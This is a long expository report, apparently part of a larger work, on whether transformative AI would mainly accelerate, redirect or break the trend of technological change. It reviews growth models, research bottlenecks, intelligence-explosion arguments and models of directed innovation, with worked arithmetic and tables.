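# Would Transformative AI Mainly Speed Up Technological Change or Alter Its Course?

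## What it means to speed up a technological path or to change it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. People who take the prospect seriously disagree about how it would affect the long-run course of technology. It might bring roughly the same inventions that were coming anyway, but sooner. It might change which inventions come, and in what order. Or it might break the trend altogether, making past progress a poor guide to the future.

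The answer matters for planning. If AI brings the same inventions sooner, a health ministry can keep its current list of expected treatments and move the dates earlier. If AI changes which treatments are invented, the ministry may prepare early for the wrong ones.

### The same path at different speeds

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes a civilisation's history as a path through a space with many dimensions, one for each of its important attributes, such as its technological capacity, its ability to coordinate and its wisdom. The history of technology alone can be pictured the same way, as a path through the space of possible technologies, with each dimension standing for progress in one field.

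Ord notes in a footnote that anyone who uses this picture must decide whether two histories count as the same if they follow the same path at different speeds or linger at different points on it. For this report's question, they should count as different histories, differing in speed but not in path. A society's technological trajectory is therefore the sequence of technologies it develops and the speed at which it moves through that sequence. AI could change the sequence, the speed or both.

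The distinction between pace and course predates the current argument about AI. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *speeding up development*, Nick Beckstead in 2013 distinguished the benefits of speeding up development from those of "trajectory changes", which included reducing the risk of existential catastrophe. Ord sorts the possible changes into advancements, speed-ups, gains and enhancements. Both were asking how to do the most good over the very long run. The question about technology is narrower, and one can ask it without deciding whether any given invention is welcome.

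### Acceleration, redirection and discontinuity

Acceleration means that the same technologies arrive in the same order, but sooner. The evidence for it would be that medicines, materials and machines that engineers had expected in twenty years arrive in five, across largely unrelated fields, while the division of research effort among those fields stays about the same. An uneven speedup would be evidence against it, even if the average pace rose, as it would if battery chemistry moved four times as fast and surgery no faster than before.

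Redirection means that the mix or order of technologies changes, whether or not the overall pace does. Signs of it would be researchers moving from some fields to others, or a technology arriving before one that forecasters had expected to come much sooner. A stable mix and order would be evidence against it. The mix of research constantly shifts for reasons unrelated to AI, so a before-and-after comparison proves little without a comparison group, such as a similar field that AI did not affect.

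A discontinuity is a break that extending the earlier trend would not have predicted. It can be a one-off jump or a lasting change in the growth rate, and the two can be hard to tell apart for some time. Suppose some measure of technological capability has grown by 2 per cent a year for a century. A sudden jump of 10 per cent puts it about five years ahead of the old trend, and it stays about five years ahead. A lasting rise to 4 per cent growth has a smaller effect at first, leaving the measure only 2 per cent above the old trend after one year. After five years it is about 10 per cent above, level with the jump, and after 36 years it is double what the old trend would have given. Telling the two apart in year five requires looking at the growth rate as well as the level.

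A return to the earlier trend would count against a lasting discontinuity, as would finding that the trend was never a straight line. A quantity that doubles every two years, for example, reaches startling values without any break, because extending the trend would have predicted them. Finding a discontinuity does not by itself show whether technological change has sped up or changed course, since the break may be in speed, direction or both.

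### Two fields

The speed and direction of technological change are closely tied. Suppose that without AI, field A would reach some milestone in 10 years and field B would reach its own in 30.

| | A arrives after | B arrives after | First to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 years | 30 years | A |
| Both fields ten times as fast | 1 year | 3 years | A |
| A twice as fast, B twenty times as fast | 5 years | 1.5 years | B |

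The tenfold speed-up in both fields is pure acceleration. In the last row, both milestones also come much earlier than they would have without AI, but their order reverses. Each field's new wait is its original wait divided by its speed-up. B's original wait is three times as long as A's, so B overtakes A if its speed-up is more than three times A's. Below that threshold, the order stays the same, but the spacing may still change. If A becomes ten times as fast and B twenty-five times, the milestones arrive after 1 year and 1.2 years, whereas without AI they would have come twenty years apart.

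Uneven acceleration is therefore a form of redirection. If AI is better at the kind of work field B requires, it shifts technological change toward B even if nobody chooses B or moves researchers into it.

Prerequisites limit how far technological change can be redirected. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg point out that the transistor could not come before electricity. Similarly, if B's milestone depends on A's, then in the last row of the table B's milestone cannot come before year 5, however fast B's researchers work. The room for redirection depends partly on how much of technology relies on earlier advances in this way.

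Even when all technologies speed up uniformly, other social processes, such as lawmaking, may not keep pace. Suppose legislators need five years after A's milestone to write rules for it, with or without AI. Without AI, the rules arrive in year 15, long before B. If all technology develops ten times as fast, A arrives in year 1, B in year 3 and the rules for A in year 6. This is still acceleration because the technologies arrive in the same order, but B now arrives while A is still unregulated. Ord makes a related point about the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which in Ord's view sped up some processes more than others and also changed humanity's trajectory in other ways.

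### Why there is a trend to compare with

All these tests depend on knowing where a technology was heading beforehand. In 1982, the economist Giovanni Dosi suggested why this is often possible. Engineers in a field share what he called a technological paradigm, by analogy with Thomas Kuhn's scientific paradigms. It is a common view of which problems matter, what users want, and which principles and search methods are likely to help. Because this shared view guides their efforts, many separate firms improve a technology in much the same direction for a long time. Dosi's term for that direction is also "trajectory", but he used it more narrowly, for the improvement of one kind of product or process rather than the whole sequence of a society's technologies.

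Dosi and Nelson (2009), in *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes*, give the example of aircraft, whose civilian and military designs followed two separate lines, each with regular improvement in the trade-offs among horsepower, take-off weight, cruising speed and range. In microelectronics, chip density, computing speed and cost per bit improved together exponentially. According to Cimoli and Dosi (1995), in *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development*, such regularities hold under different market conditions, including different relative prices, and when they do break, the break tends to come with a radical change in the underlying knowledge, that is, a new paradigm.

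If that is right, much depends on how AI helps engineers. Faster searching within an existing paradigm should look like acceleration along a familiar line, whereas if AI supplies new principles that open a new paradigm, the result should look more like redirection, and perhaps like a discontinuity too. But the baselines are rough. Dosi and Nelson stress that even when a technology's direction is predictable, people are very uncertain about how long the next step will take and what it will cost. They cite systematic errors in forecasts of research costs, demand for new products, and the profits from those products. A technology may therefore arrive ten years earlier than experts predicted only because their forecast was wrong.

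### General-purpose technologies

Dosi's paradigms are fairly small units, such as the semiconductor or the internal combustion engine. Economists who study whole eras of growth use a larger unit, the general-purpose technology. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies*, describe the technologies of any period as a tree, with a handful of basic ones at the top and, below them, many products and industries that draw on them. They give three criteria for the technologies at the top.

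One is pervasiveness, meaning that many industries use the technology because it performs a generic function. The steam engine and later the electric motor provided continuous rotary motion, and electronics provides binary logic. It is seldom obvious in advance how widely such a function will apply. The two economists give the example of carburetion in a car engine, which hardly anyone would have thought of as computing.

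A general-purpose technology must also have room for continual improvement. For example, the price of memory chips fell from over four dollars per kilobit in the early 1970s to less than one cent by about 1990, and each drop made more uses worth trying.

The theory relies most on the remaining criterion, innovational complementarity, which means that an advance in the general-purpose technology makes research in the industries that use it more productive. Steam-powered factories had to group their machines around belts and shafts. Electric motors let engineers put each machine wherever the flow of work required. This made it profitable to work on redesigning factories, a benefit well beyond cheaper power.

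Better factories also lead to better motors, because they increase demand for motors and give motor makers more reason to improve them. Better motors then give factory designers more to work with. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argue that a market left to itself will make too little use of this feedback, because each side pays for its own research but collects only part of the benefit, and neither can easily foresee what the other will invent. If the two deal only at arm's length, both will innovate "too little, too late."

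A general-purpose technology, usually cited as a source of acceleration, can meet all three criteria without helping every industry equally. An industry with many uses for rotary motion gains more from a better motor than one with few. As in the arithmetic of fields A and B, a technology that complements some kinds of research much more than others will change the order in which advances arrive as well as their speed.

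### Light bulbs, dynamos and microscopes

The economists Martin Neil Baily, David Byrne, Aidan Kane and Paul Soto have sorted inventions by how long they go on raising the growth of productivity, or output per hour of work. In a 2025 working paper, *Generative AI at the crossroads*, they take the light bulb as the ordinary case. Productivity grows faster while people are installing light bulbs. Once everyone has them, output per hour is permanently higher but growth falls back to its old rate. This is a level effect, as against a growth effect, which is a lasting rise in the rate at which output grows. (While the bulbs are still spreading, a level effect can easily pass for a growth effect.)

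The dynamo, which generates electric current, stands for general-purpose technologies. It kept improving and prompting new uses, so its contribution to growth lasted much longer. The compound microscope stands for the "invention of a method of invention", a tool that makes research more productive by improving observation, analysis, communication or organisation. Such a tool need not be general. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg note that the economist Zvi Griliches used almost the same phrase in 1957 for hybrid corn, a method of breeding better corn for particular localities that had no other use.

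In the spring of 2026, Baily, Byrne and colleagues wrote in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* that generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, looks like both a dynamo and a microscope. They called the evidence suggestive. Estimates of adoption vary with the firms surveyed. A representative US Census Bureau survey found about 17 per cent of firms using AI of any kind in March 2026, while a McKinsey survey weighted towards large corporations had found 88 per cent the previous November. Improvement in the underlying technology is easier to document. The price of computation on graphics processors, the chips that run these models, fell by about 24 per cent a year between 2007 and 2024. Examples of generative AI as a microscope include reconstructing imperfect images from instruments and using "digital twins" (simulated stand-ins for real systems)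 in drug discovery and materials research.

Baily and colleagues expect a noteworthy rise in productivity, but list five headwinds that leave a wide range of outcomes open. Firms may not reorganise themselves enough to benefit. Complementary investments take time. Engineers had worked out the fundamentals of modern computing by the end of the 1940s, but productivity surged only some fifty years later. Investors may build far more data centres than are needed. How far generative AI can uncover fundamental laws, and so how much it can add to science, was still debated. The last headwind is that earlier digital technologies, including machine learning, are already part of the growth trend, and their effect may be fading. Generative AI might have to match their contribution just to keep growth at its past rate, in which case a very important technology would leave no visible break in the statistics.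 In *Generative AI*, a companion paper, the same four economists (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) add that the gains will take a long time to arrive.

### How transformative is transformative?

A technology can be general-purpose without being transformative in the sense of the opening definition, but writers on AI often conflate the two. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) compared four existing definitions and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. One required "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" without defining "radical". Another covered everything between a system for one narrow task and a superintelligence. The comparison with the agricultural or industrial revolution comes from Holden Karnofsky in 2016, and it does not define "comparable" either.

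Their remedy is a scale with three levels. At every level, the change must be practically irreversible, meaning that even a motivated group could not undo it with the knowledge and resources available. The levels differ in how broad and how extreme the change is. Narrowly transformative AI would permanently change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. Transformative AI, on their scale, would affect most important aspects of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI would also change the trend in basic measures of human progress and well-being, which they think only the agricultural and industrial revolutions have done. Most people use "transformative AI" to mean this highest level, and the term has that meaning in the chapters that follow.

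The scale measures the size of a change but captures little about its form. If world output began to rise sharply, that would meet the definition whether the inventions behind it were expected ones that arrived early or quite different ones. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also observe that changes of the highest level seem to have come from clusters of technologies, perhaps together with other social factors, rather than from any single technology. AI may be unusual because it is a method that can itself produce a cluster of technologies.

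No one can compare the same century with and without transformative AI, so the evidence about its effects is indirect. Economists have modelled how far AI could raise the rate of invention and which inventions it would favour. Historians have studied steam, electricity and computing, and their accounts can be checked against patent and growth statistics. AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, suddenly gave one field of science a powerful new tool, so its effects can be studied almost as a natural experiment. Other evidence includes studies of what researchers work on once they use AI, the discoveries AI systems had made by late 2026, expert forecasts, and partly philosophical arguments about whether a changed path stays changed.

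## Economic models of how far AI can raise the rate of innovation

Economists who study how AI might affect growth usually start from an idea production function, an equation that relates the rate of technological progress to the amount of research and to how far technology has already come. In a common form, with ^ marking a power, it is:

growth rate of A = constant × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, which economists usually measure by total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and equipment. S is research effort, roughly the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) reflects how well researchers can work in parallel. If it is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers raises the growth rate by only about 68 per cent, because some duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) reflects how much harder ideas become to find as technology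 advances. If it is 1, the same number of researchers produces half the growth rate once A has doubled.

In 2020, Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors used this framework to study the period since 1930. The effective number of researchers had grown about twentyfold, while technology had improved at a roughly constant rate. Their data imply a β of 3.1 if λ is 1, or 2.4 if λ is 0.75. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought, uses a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4.

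In the long run, technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. With those values, research effort that grows by 4 per cent a year, close to the average since 1930, sustains technological growth of 1.25 per cent a year. If the number of researchers stopped growing, progress would slow every year.

### When machines do the research

Human research effort depends on how many people there are, but society can build more machines. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey they revised in 2025, ask what would happen if machines could replace people in research but not in the rest of the economy. Better technology would raise output, some of the output would pay for more machines, and the machines would do more research. If research machinery grows in proportion to A, then S^λ becomes A^λ, and the equation reduces to:

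dA/dt = g·A^p, where p = 1 + λ − β

Here dA/dt is the yearly increase in technology, and g is technology's growth rate at the start, when A = 1. The long-run result depends on whether p is above or below 1.

Suppose p is 1.5. The growth rate is then g times the square root of A, so technology that is four times as good improves twice as fast. Rearranging the equation as A^(−1.5) dA = g dt and integrating from A = 1 gives:

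A = 1 / (1 − gt/2)^2

The bracketed term shrinks to zero at t = 2/g, and A becomes infinite, which economists call a growth singularity. This happens after 100 years if the starting growth rate is 2 per cent, and after 10 years if it is 20 per cent.

If p is 0.5, the solution is A = (1 + gt/2)^2, which never becomes infinite. If p is exactly 1, technology grows at a constant rate. With g at 2 per cent, the level of technology develops as follows:

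| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 90 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 100 |
| 99 | 3.96 | 7.2 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

On the runaway path, growth accelerates slowly at first, rising only from 2 to 4 per cent a year over the first 50 years. When p is below 1, growth slows for ever, however high g is. In that case, a sudden, large increase in the number of artificial researchers would bring progress sooner, but growth would still slow.

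The estimates of Bloom and his co-authors put p far below 1, at −1.1 if λ is 1 and −0.65 if λ is 0.75. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research alone would not sustain even steady exponential growth if the population stayed constant. If the population grew, it would raise the long-run growth rate of technology from about a third of the population's growth rate to about half.

That still leaves room for a large temporary surge. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The chips' total capacity had been doubling about every ten months, so research effort could multiply many times before the supply of chips became a limit. In the terms of the light bulb and the dynamo, this would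 be mainly a level effect, though possibly an enormous one.

### Why the exponents may be different for AI

The estimates come from a century of human research, and AI research may differ in ways that raise p. Human researchers are separate brains that exchange information slowly, whereas a larger computing budget can pay for one larger, well-integrated system. Research has also drawn in less able people as it has expanded. Trammell and Korinek cite work by Ekerdt and Wu that puts λ/β at about three-fifths, rather than one-third, after adjusting for the resulting decline in average ability. An AI company would not face the same decline, because it could run many copies of its best model. Three-fifths is still too low for a singularity, since p exceeds 1 only if λ is greater than β.

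Some industries are well above that threshold. Semiconductors improved about five times as fast as their research workforce grew, so λ/β was about 5. If λ is 1, p is 1.8. The ratio also seems to be above 1 for software efficiency. An economy whose technology depended only on chips and software could therefore see runaway growth once machines did the research. But these industries also benefited from advances elsewhere, so the simple ratio overstates what their own researchers contributed. Their progress may also depend on information that comes only from people using products and doing their jobs. In that case, even a vast number of virtual researchers would have to wait for the rest of the economy to generate data.

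A more basic problem is that the historical record gives only the ratio of λ to β, so both could be large or both could be close to zero. If both are close to zero, ideas are not getting much harder to find, but extra researchers add little because experiments have to follow one another. Growth then approaches a ceiling no matter how many researchers there are. Forecasts about AI software have a similar problem. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that the conventional method infers an explosive feedback loop from the fact that algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown. That inference is unreliable if a million copies of a researcher cannot usefully work at once.

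### Bottlenecks

The idea production function treats research as one activity, but a project consists of many steps. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI learns to do 90 days' worth of the work instantly. If the rest is unchanged, the project takes 10 days, a tenfold speed-up. If AI can do only half the work, the project takes 50 days, a twofold speed-up, however well AI does its half. In computer science, this relationship is called Amdahl's law.

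Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a research field in which three things determine how much AI speeds up progress: the share of research tasks AI can do, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Bottlenecks are stronger when good performance on one task does less to make up for poor performance on another. In his main example, progress depends on the harmonic mean of the results on all tasks, which gives the most weight to the weakest results. Initially, a third of research spending goes to machines and other non-labour inputs, and the rest goes to people.

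| What AI does with unlimited productivity | Rate of progress, as a multiple of the old rate |
|---|---|
| Half of the tasks that non-labour inputs do now | 1.44 |
| All the tasks that non-labour inputs do now | 2.25 |
| All of those, and a quarter of the human tasks | 4 |
| All of those, and 90 per cent of the human tasks | 225 |

These multiples are larger than the ones for the 100-day project because Jones holds the budget fixed and lets managers reallocate it. If only the human tasks, which took two-thirds of the original spending, still cost anything, removing the other third of the work speeds research up 1.5 times. The money saved also buys 1.5 times as much of each remaining task, so the total speedup is 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 times. This assumes that laboratories can hire the extra people at the going wage. Jones defends the assumption because research is only about 3 per cent of the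 economy, but it is less safe if the remaining tasks need scarce specialists.

Jones counts AI as transformative if it raises the rate of progress tenfold. In this example, no level of machine intelligence can achieve that until AI takes over about half of the human research tasks. If AI takes over 60 per cent, AI and other machines must become about 100 times as productive as machines are now. At 80 per cent, ten times is enough. Widening the range of tasks AI can do therefore matters more than making it better at the tasks it already does.

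The evidence for strong bottlenecks comes partly from a 2019 study by Ahmadpoor and Jones. Across hundreds of scientific and technological fields, they found that tasks always complemented one another in this way, and that the harmonic mean was about right for the typical field. However, they inferred this from differences among the people on research teams, not among machines. Jones also points out that a computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy has not improved nearly as fast.

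That example is also limited, because computers took over a narrow set of tasks, such as calculation, and left people to choose the question and interpret the answer. A system that can also do those things removes some of the bottlenecks that held back earlier tools. Jones's own model allows enormous speed-ups in mathematics or software design, where thinking is nearly all of the work, but the gains could be modest in drug development or particle physics, where experiments take up much more of it.

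### Automating production as well

Trammell and Korinek consider automating production the more robust route to much faster growth. If machines can make everything, including more machines, an economy can grow without more workers. Suppose each machine can build 0.3 new machines a year and does nothing else. The stock of machines then grows by 30 per cent a year, before wear and tear, even if nobody invents anything. If machines also become better at building machines, the growth rate keeps rising.

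Limited natural resources would slow growth, though perhaps not by much. Land and other natural resources now earn less than 5 per cent of income. In a version of the model where a fixed resource earns 5 per cent and machines can replace all labour, the long-run growth rate is still more than ten times what it would be without automation.

Much of this growth would consist of more machines of the same kinds, so output could rise sharply while the rate of invention stayed the same. Automated production contributes to innovation by supplying research with equipment and money. When machines do all the research and some of the production, Trammell and Korinek's condition for a singularity is that λ/(1 − α) exceeds β, where α measures how strongly output depends on machines and other capital. With λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, α has to exceed about 0.69, compared with roughly 0.33 today. A society could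 therefore fully automate research and still be far from a singularity, then cross the threshold as robots spread through factories, building sites and mines.

Their result is conditional, and they give no probability that such machines will arrive soon, but they argue that if machines that can do all work are possible at any price, rising wages will eventually make them worth building. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes another route to infinite output in finite time, in which firms accumulate data as well as equipment. The data bring diminishing returns but never wear out. They keep making machines more productive until the machines can effectively replace labour.

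### How long do weak links hold growth back?

The leading models disagree mostly about what happens between partial and full automation. In a 2019 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, output requires many tasks, all of them essential. Whenever the share of tasks left to people halves, people can devote twice as much labor to each remaining task. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, the economy grows at a steady rate, so automation can continue for centuries without speeding up growth. If AI fully automates both goods production and research, growth can become explosive, but any essential task that is hard to improve holds it back.

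Partial automation of research can even slow growth. In an appendix to the same work, which Trammell and Korinek discuss, invention takes two stages and AI speeds up only one. An inventor who succeeds at the other stage then has a shorter monopoly before a rival's product arrives, so fewer firms try.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Charles Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates these limits, calling the essential tasks weak links. In its main case, if AI did everything that software does now with infinite productivity, American output would rise by less than 1 per cent, because software is only about 2 per cent of the economy. If AI did cognitive work worth a third of the economy with infinite productivity, output would rise by 18 per cent. These gains are one-off and assume that other workers and machines stay where they are. If bottlenecks were only as strong as in Benjamin Jones's example,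 automating that third would raise output by 50 per cent.

Jones and Tonetti then let automation spread through both production and research. In one simulation, machines throughout the economy keep improving at the pace typical of American business since 1950. Growth rises from 2 per cent to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than under the old trend. In another, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some tasks always require people. If a few tasks always do, growth eventually falls to the slow rate at which people get better at those tasks.

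Neither simulation is a forecast, and the computer-industry version starts with growth of 4.2 per cent, about twice the actual rate. Both also rest on fragile historical estimates. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT's research tool to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. Their central finding is that, across private business, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

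The weak-links argument does not depend on those figures. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) identifies it as a main reason economists expect so much less growth than AI researchers do. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will not accelerate much until machines have replaced people at the vast majority of weak links. He nonetheless calls AI probably the most transformative technology of the modern era, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

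*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more dramatic result by linking several research sectors. Advances in one sector make research in others more productive, as when better software helps engineers design better chips. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. This can happen even when progress in an individual sector would slow down on its own.

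In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors lead to a growth singularity within six years. This result depends heavily on automation spreading through the remaining tasks fast enough to overcome bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti also find a growth explosion when machines improve fast and can eventually do every task, but theirs takes decades. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how quickly bottlenecks will disappear. Past automation is a poor guide to that speed if AI can learn new tasks much faster than earlier machines could.

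Forethought's earlier *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gave rough odds that each of three separate feedback loops in AI development would keep progress accelerating: about 50 per cent for better software alone, about 65 per cent for better chip designs alone, and about 80 per cent for making more chips. These are rough judgements about progress in AI itself, which could accelerate without medicine or construction following at the same pace.

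At the other extreme, Daron Acemoglu expects, in a much-cited estimate, that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to American productivity growth over ten years. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year, which would raise productivity by about 7 per cent over a decade, compared with under 1 per cent on Acemoglu's estimate. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) explains that Acemoglu's figure is so low because he counts only tasks that firms can profitably automate, and allows for smaller savings on complex tasks than on the relatively easy ones that most studies have examined.

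Acemoglu's method suits a technology that helps people do their present jobs more cheaply. It focuses on production and largely leaves out AI's effect on research, which is what produces explosive growth in the models that predict it. His estimate could therefore be right about AI as an office tool but of little use for understanding a world in which AI systems run research programmes.

### A century of progress in a decade

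In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI will probably bring a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten, if companies keep expanding it without an agreement to slow down. They first compare the growth of AI and human research effort. In early 2025, the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends allow the number of copies that can run to grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4 per cent.

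When AI contributes little to research, even 25-fold growth in its contribution makes little difference to the total. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI's contribution is likely to equal that of all human researchers within two decades. From then on, total research effort would grow almost as fast as AI's contribution.

They use the idea production function to estimate how much research effort it would take to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. Technology would have to grow by 12.5 per cent a year instead of 1.25. With λ at 0.75, raising the rate tenfold at once takes about 21.5 times as many researchers. But the difficulty of finding new ideas would then also rise ten times as fast, so research effort would have to grow by 40 per cent a year instead of 4, or about 29-fold over the decade. Multiplying 21.5 by 29 gives a total increase of about 620-fold.

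Their conservative scenario far exceeds this, with AI research effort growing fivefold a year for ten years, or about ten million-fold in total. Technology then improves about fiftyfold, the equivalent of more than 300 years of progress at the old rate. Because ten million is so much larger than 620, the argument holds even if the assumed growth rate of AI is much too high, and effort that doubled every year would be enough.

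The result is much more sensitive to the shape of the equation. Bloom and his co-authors studied a twentyfold increase in researchers, but MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that λ would stay at 0.75 through a ten-million-fold increase. In a footnote, they credit Trammell with an alternative in which each doubling of effort adds a constant amount to the growth rate, because researchers run out of work they can do in parallel. Under this alternative, a ten-million-fold increase raises technological growth from 1.5 per cent a year to 19.6 per cent, even if ideas do not get harder to find.

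That is about thirteen times the starting rate, but technology reaches that rate only at the end of the decade. If effort grows steadily, the average rate over the ten years is about 10.5 per cent, which gives about 70 years' worth of progress. Accounting for ideas getting harder to find would reduce the figure further. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that on this version "the case no longer seems clear."

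Physical work is another bottleneck, because drug trials take time and laboratories need equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that abundant thinking would help people choose better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations, and that robots could later run many of the remaining experiments. To be cautious, they assume that ten times as much cognitive effort is needed as in their simple model, and find that AI would still supply far more than enough.

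But extra thinking can make up for a bottleneck only if it shortens the slow step. If 20 of a project's 100 days are spent on something AI cannot speed up, the project can go at most five times faster, however many AI researchers work on it. The replies about simulation and robots are reasonable because both would shorten those 20 days. Nobody has measured by how much, however, and the tenfold allowance is an assumption.

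MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could supply a century's worth even if medicine and particle physics made no progress. Benjamin Jones thinks slow fields limit overall progress more than they would in an average, because their products are hard to replace. Cheap software does not make up for expensive housing or an untreated disease. On this view, bottlenecks exist both within each field and across the economy, so a tenfold speed-up in half of all fields could raise economic growth by much less than tenfold.

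The case that research-grade thinking will become abundant is therefore much stronger than the case for a century of progress in a decade. Such rapid progress would also require robots, simulations or new methods to remove most of the physical delays, and millions of AI researchers to find useful work at the same time.

A much smaller acceleration would still matter. Benjamin Jones calculates that if productivity growth rose from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent a year, living standards would be about 50 times today's level after 150 years.

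### Technology as a single number

Most of these models represent all technology with a single variable, A. They can show how strong a feedback loop has to be for A to accelerate, but not which inventions raise A. Even perfect estimates of λ and β would therefore not show whether AI had changed the course of technology as well as its speed.

A few models are more detailed. Benjamin Jones's model applies to one field at a time, and Davidson and colleagues' model connects several research sectors. Both allow fields to speed up by different amounts, which may itself change the order of inventions. Neither model includes fields that nobody has thought of yet.

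A growth singularity means that the feedback is strong enough for growth to keep accelerating until something outside the model, such as a shortage of energy, limits it. It is not a prediction that output will become infinite, which is physically impossible. The equations do not determine how high growth would get before reaching such a limit.

Growth statistics may not show for decades how far AI can raise the rate of innovation. Jones and Tonetti run their business-as-usual simulation under three assumptions about the last few per cent of tasks. Growth eventually explodes if machines can do them all, and becomes very slow if people must always do some. The growth paths are indistinguishable for about the next 75 years.

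## Economic models of how AI changes the direction of innovation

A model needs at least two kinds of invention, and a reason for AI to favour one of them, to represent a change of course. Economists have suggested several reasons: AI may be better at the work required in some fields than in others, it may change how ambitious researchers' projects are, and it may change which inventions are profitable.

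### Fields that speed up by different amounts

The simplest way AI can change the direction of innovation is by speeding up some fields more than others. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, to speed up more than those that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development.

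Suppose a mathematical result and a new drug would each take ten years, and that thinking takes up 95 per cent of that time for the result and 40 per cent for the drug. If AI did all the thinking instantly, the result would arrive after six months and the drug after six years. A bottleneck that limits how much AI speeds up one field can therefore change which advances come first.

Gains may be just as uneven within a field. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) divides research into stages and finds that the returns to AI differ by stage as well as by subject. Biology, for example, has plenty of data to search, while physics has few unexplained anomalies to work from. Design tools, such as the protein-structure system AlphaFold, are strong, whereas tools for generating questions have subtler effects. If that pattern lasts, research could shift towards problems that people have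 already posed.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that faster technology would change the course of history simply because people and institutions would lag behind it. They imagine people living through the technological change of 1925 to 2025 while awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed a decision forced within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

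This is a good argument that decisions would change, but a weaker one that what gets invented would change. The direction of innovation would change only if the hurried decisions affected later research, as when a war draws scientists into weapons work. The argument also does not show which technologies would gain.

### Ideas as combinations

Other models concern the kind of project researchers choose. Many build on a 1998 paper by the economist Martin Weitzman, who compared the growth of knowledge to plant breeding, with existing ideas crossed to produce new ones. Weitzman's example was Thomas Edison, who arrived at domestic electric lighting by combining the light bulb with the layout of a gas distribution network. Possible combinations multiply much faster than ideas do. Ten ideas make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. The hard part is finding the few worth developing, and AI might help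 with that.

Bazzichi and colleagues turn this into a model of competing firms. Each firm chooses how far apart the ideas it combines will be. Distant combinations are less likely to succeed but add more to knowledge when they do. The successful firm earns monopoly profits until the next innovation displaces it.

In the model, AI performs some share of the research tasks and helps most with projects that combine distant ideas. With the values in the paper's main simulation, a project at distance 1 succeeds without AI at 37 per cent of the rate of one that combines nearly identical ideas, and a project at distance 3 succeeds at 5 per cent of that rate. When AI does half the tasks, these figures rise to 61 and 22 per cent. AI therefore makes the nearer project about 1.6 times as likely to succeed in a given year, and the more distant one about 4.5 times as likely.

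That alone would make firms steadily more ambitious. But their rivals have the same tools, and cheaper research brings in new firms. A radical success also opens up more follow-on research than an incremental one, so it attracts the competitors who will displace it. A firm considering a radical project can therefore expect to earn more if it succeeds, but for a shorter time.

In the main simulation, the distance firms choose rises until AI does about 80 per cent of research tasks, then falls. When distant discoveries are assumed to be more valuable and more fertile, with less crowding among researchers, the distance peaks when AI does only about 25 per cent of tasks. Knowledge growth still speeds up until AI does about 70 per cent of tasks, because frequent small advances make up for the loss of large ones, and then slows.

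The two reversals differ greatly in size. Solving the model's equations with each set of values gives these distances:

| | No AI | At the peak | AI does all the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main simulation | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Alternative values | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

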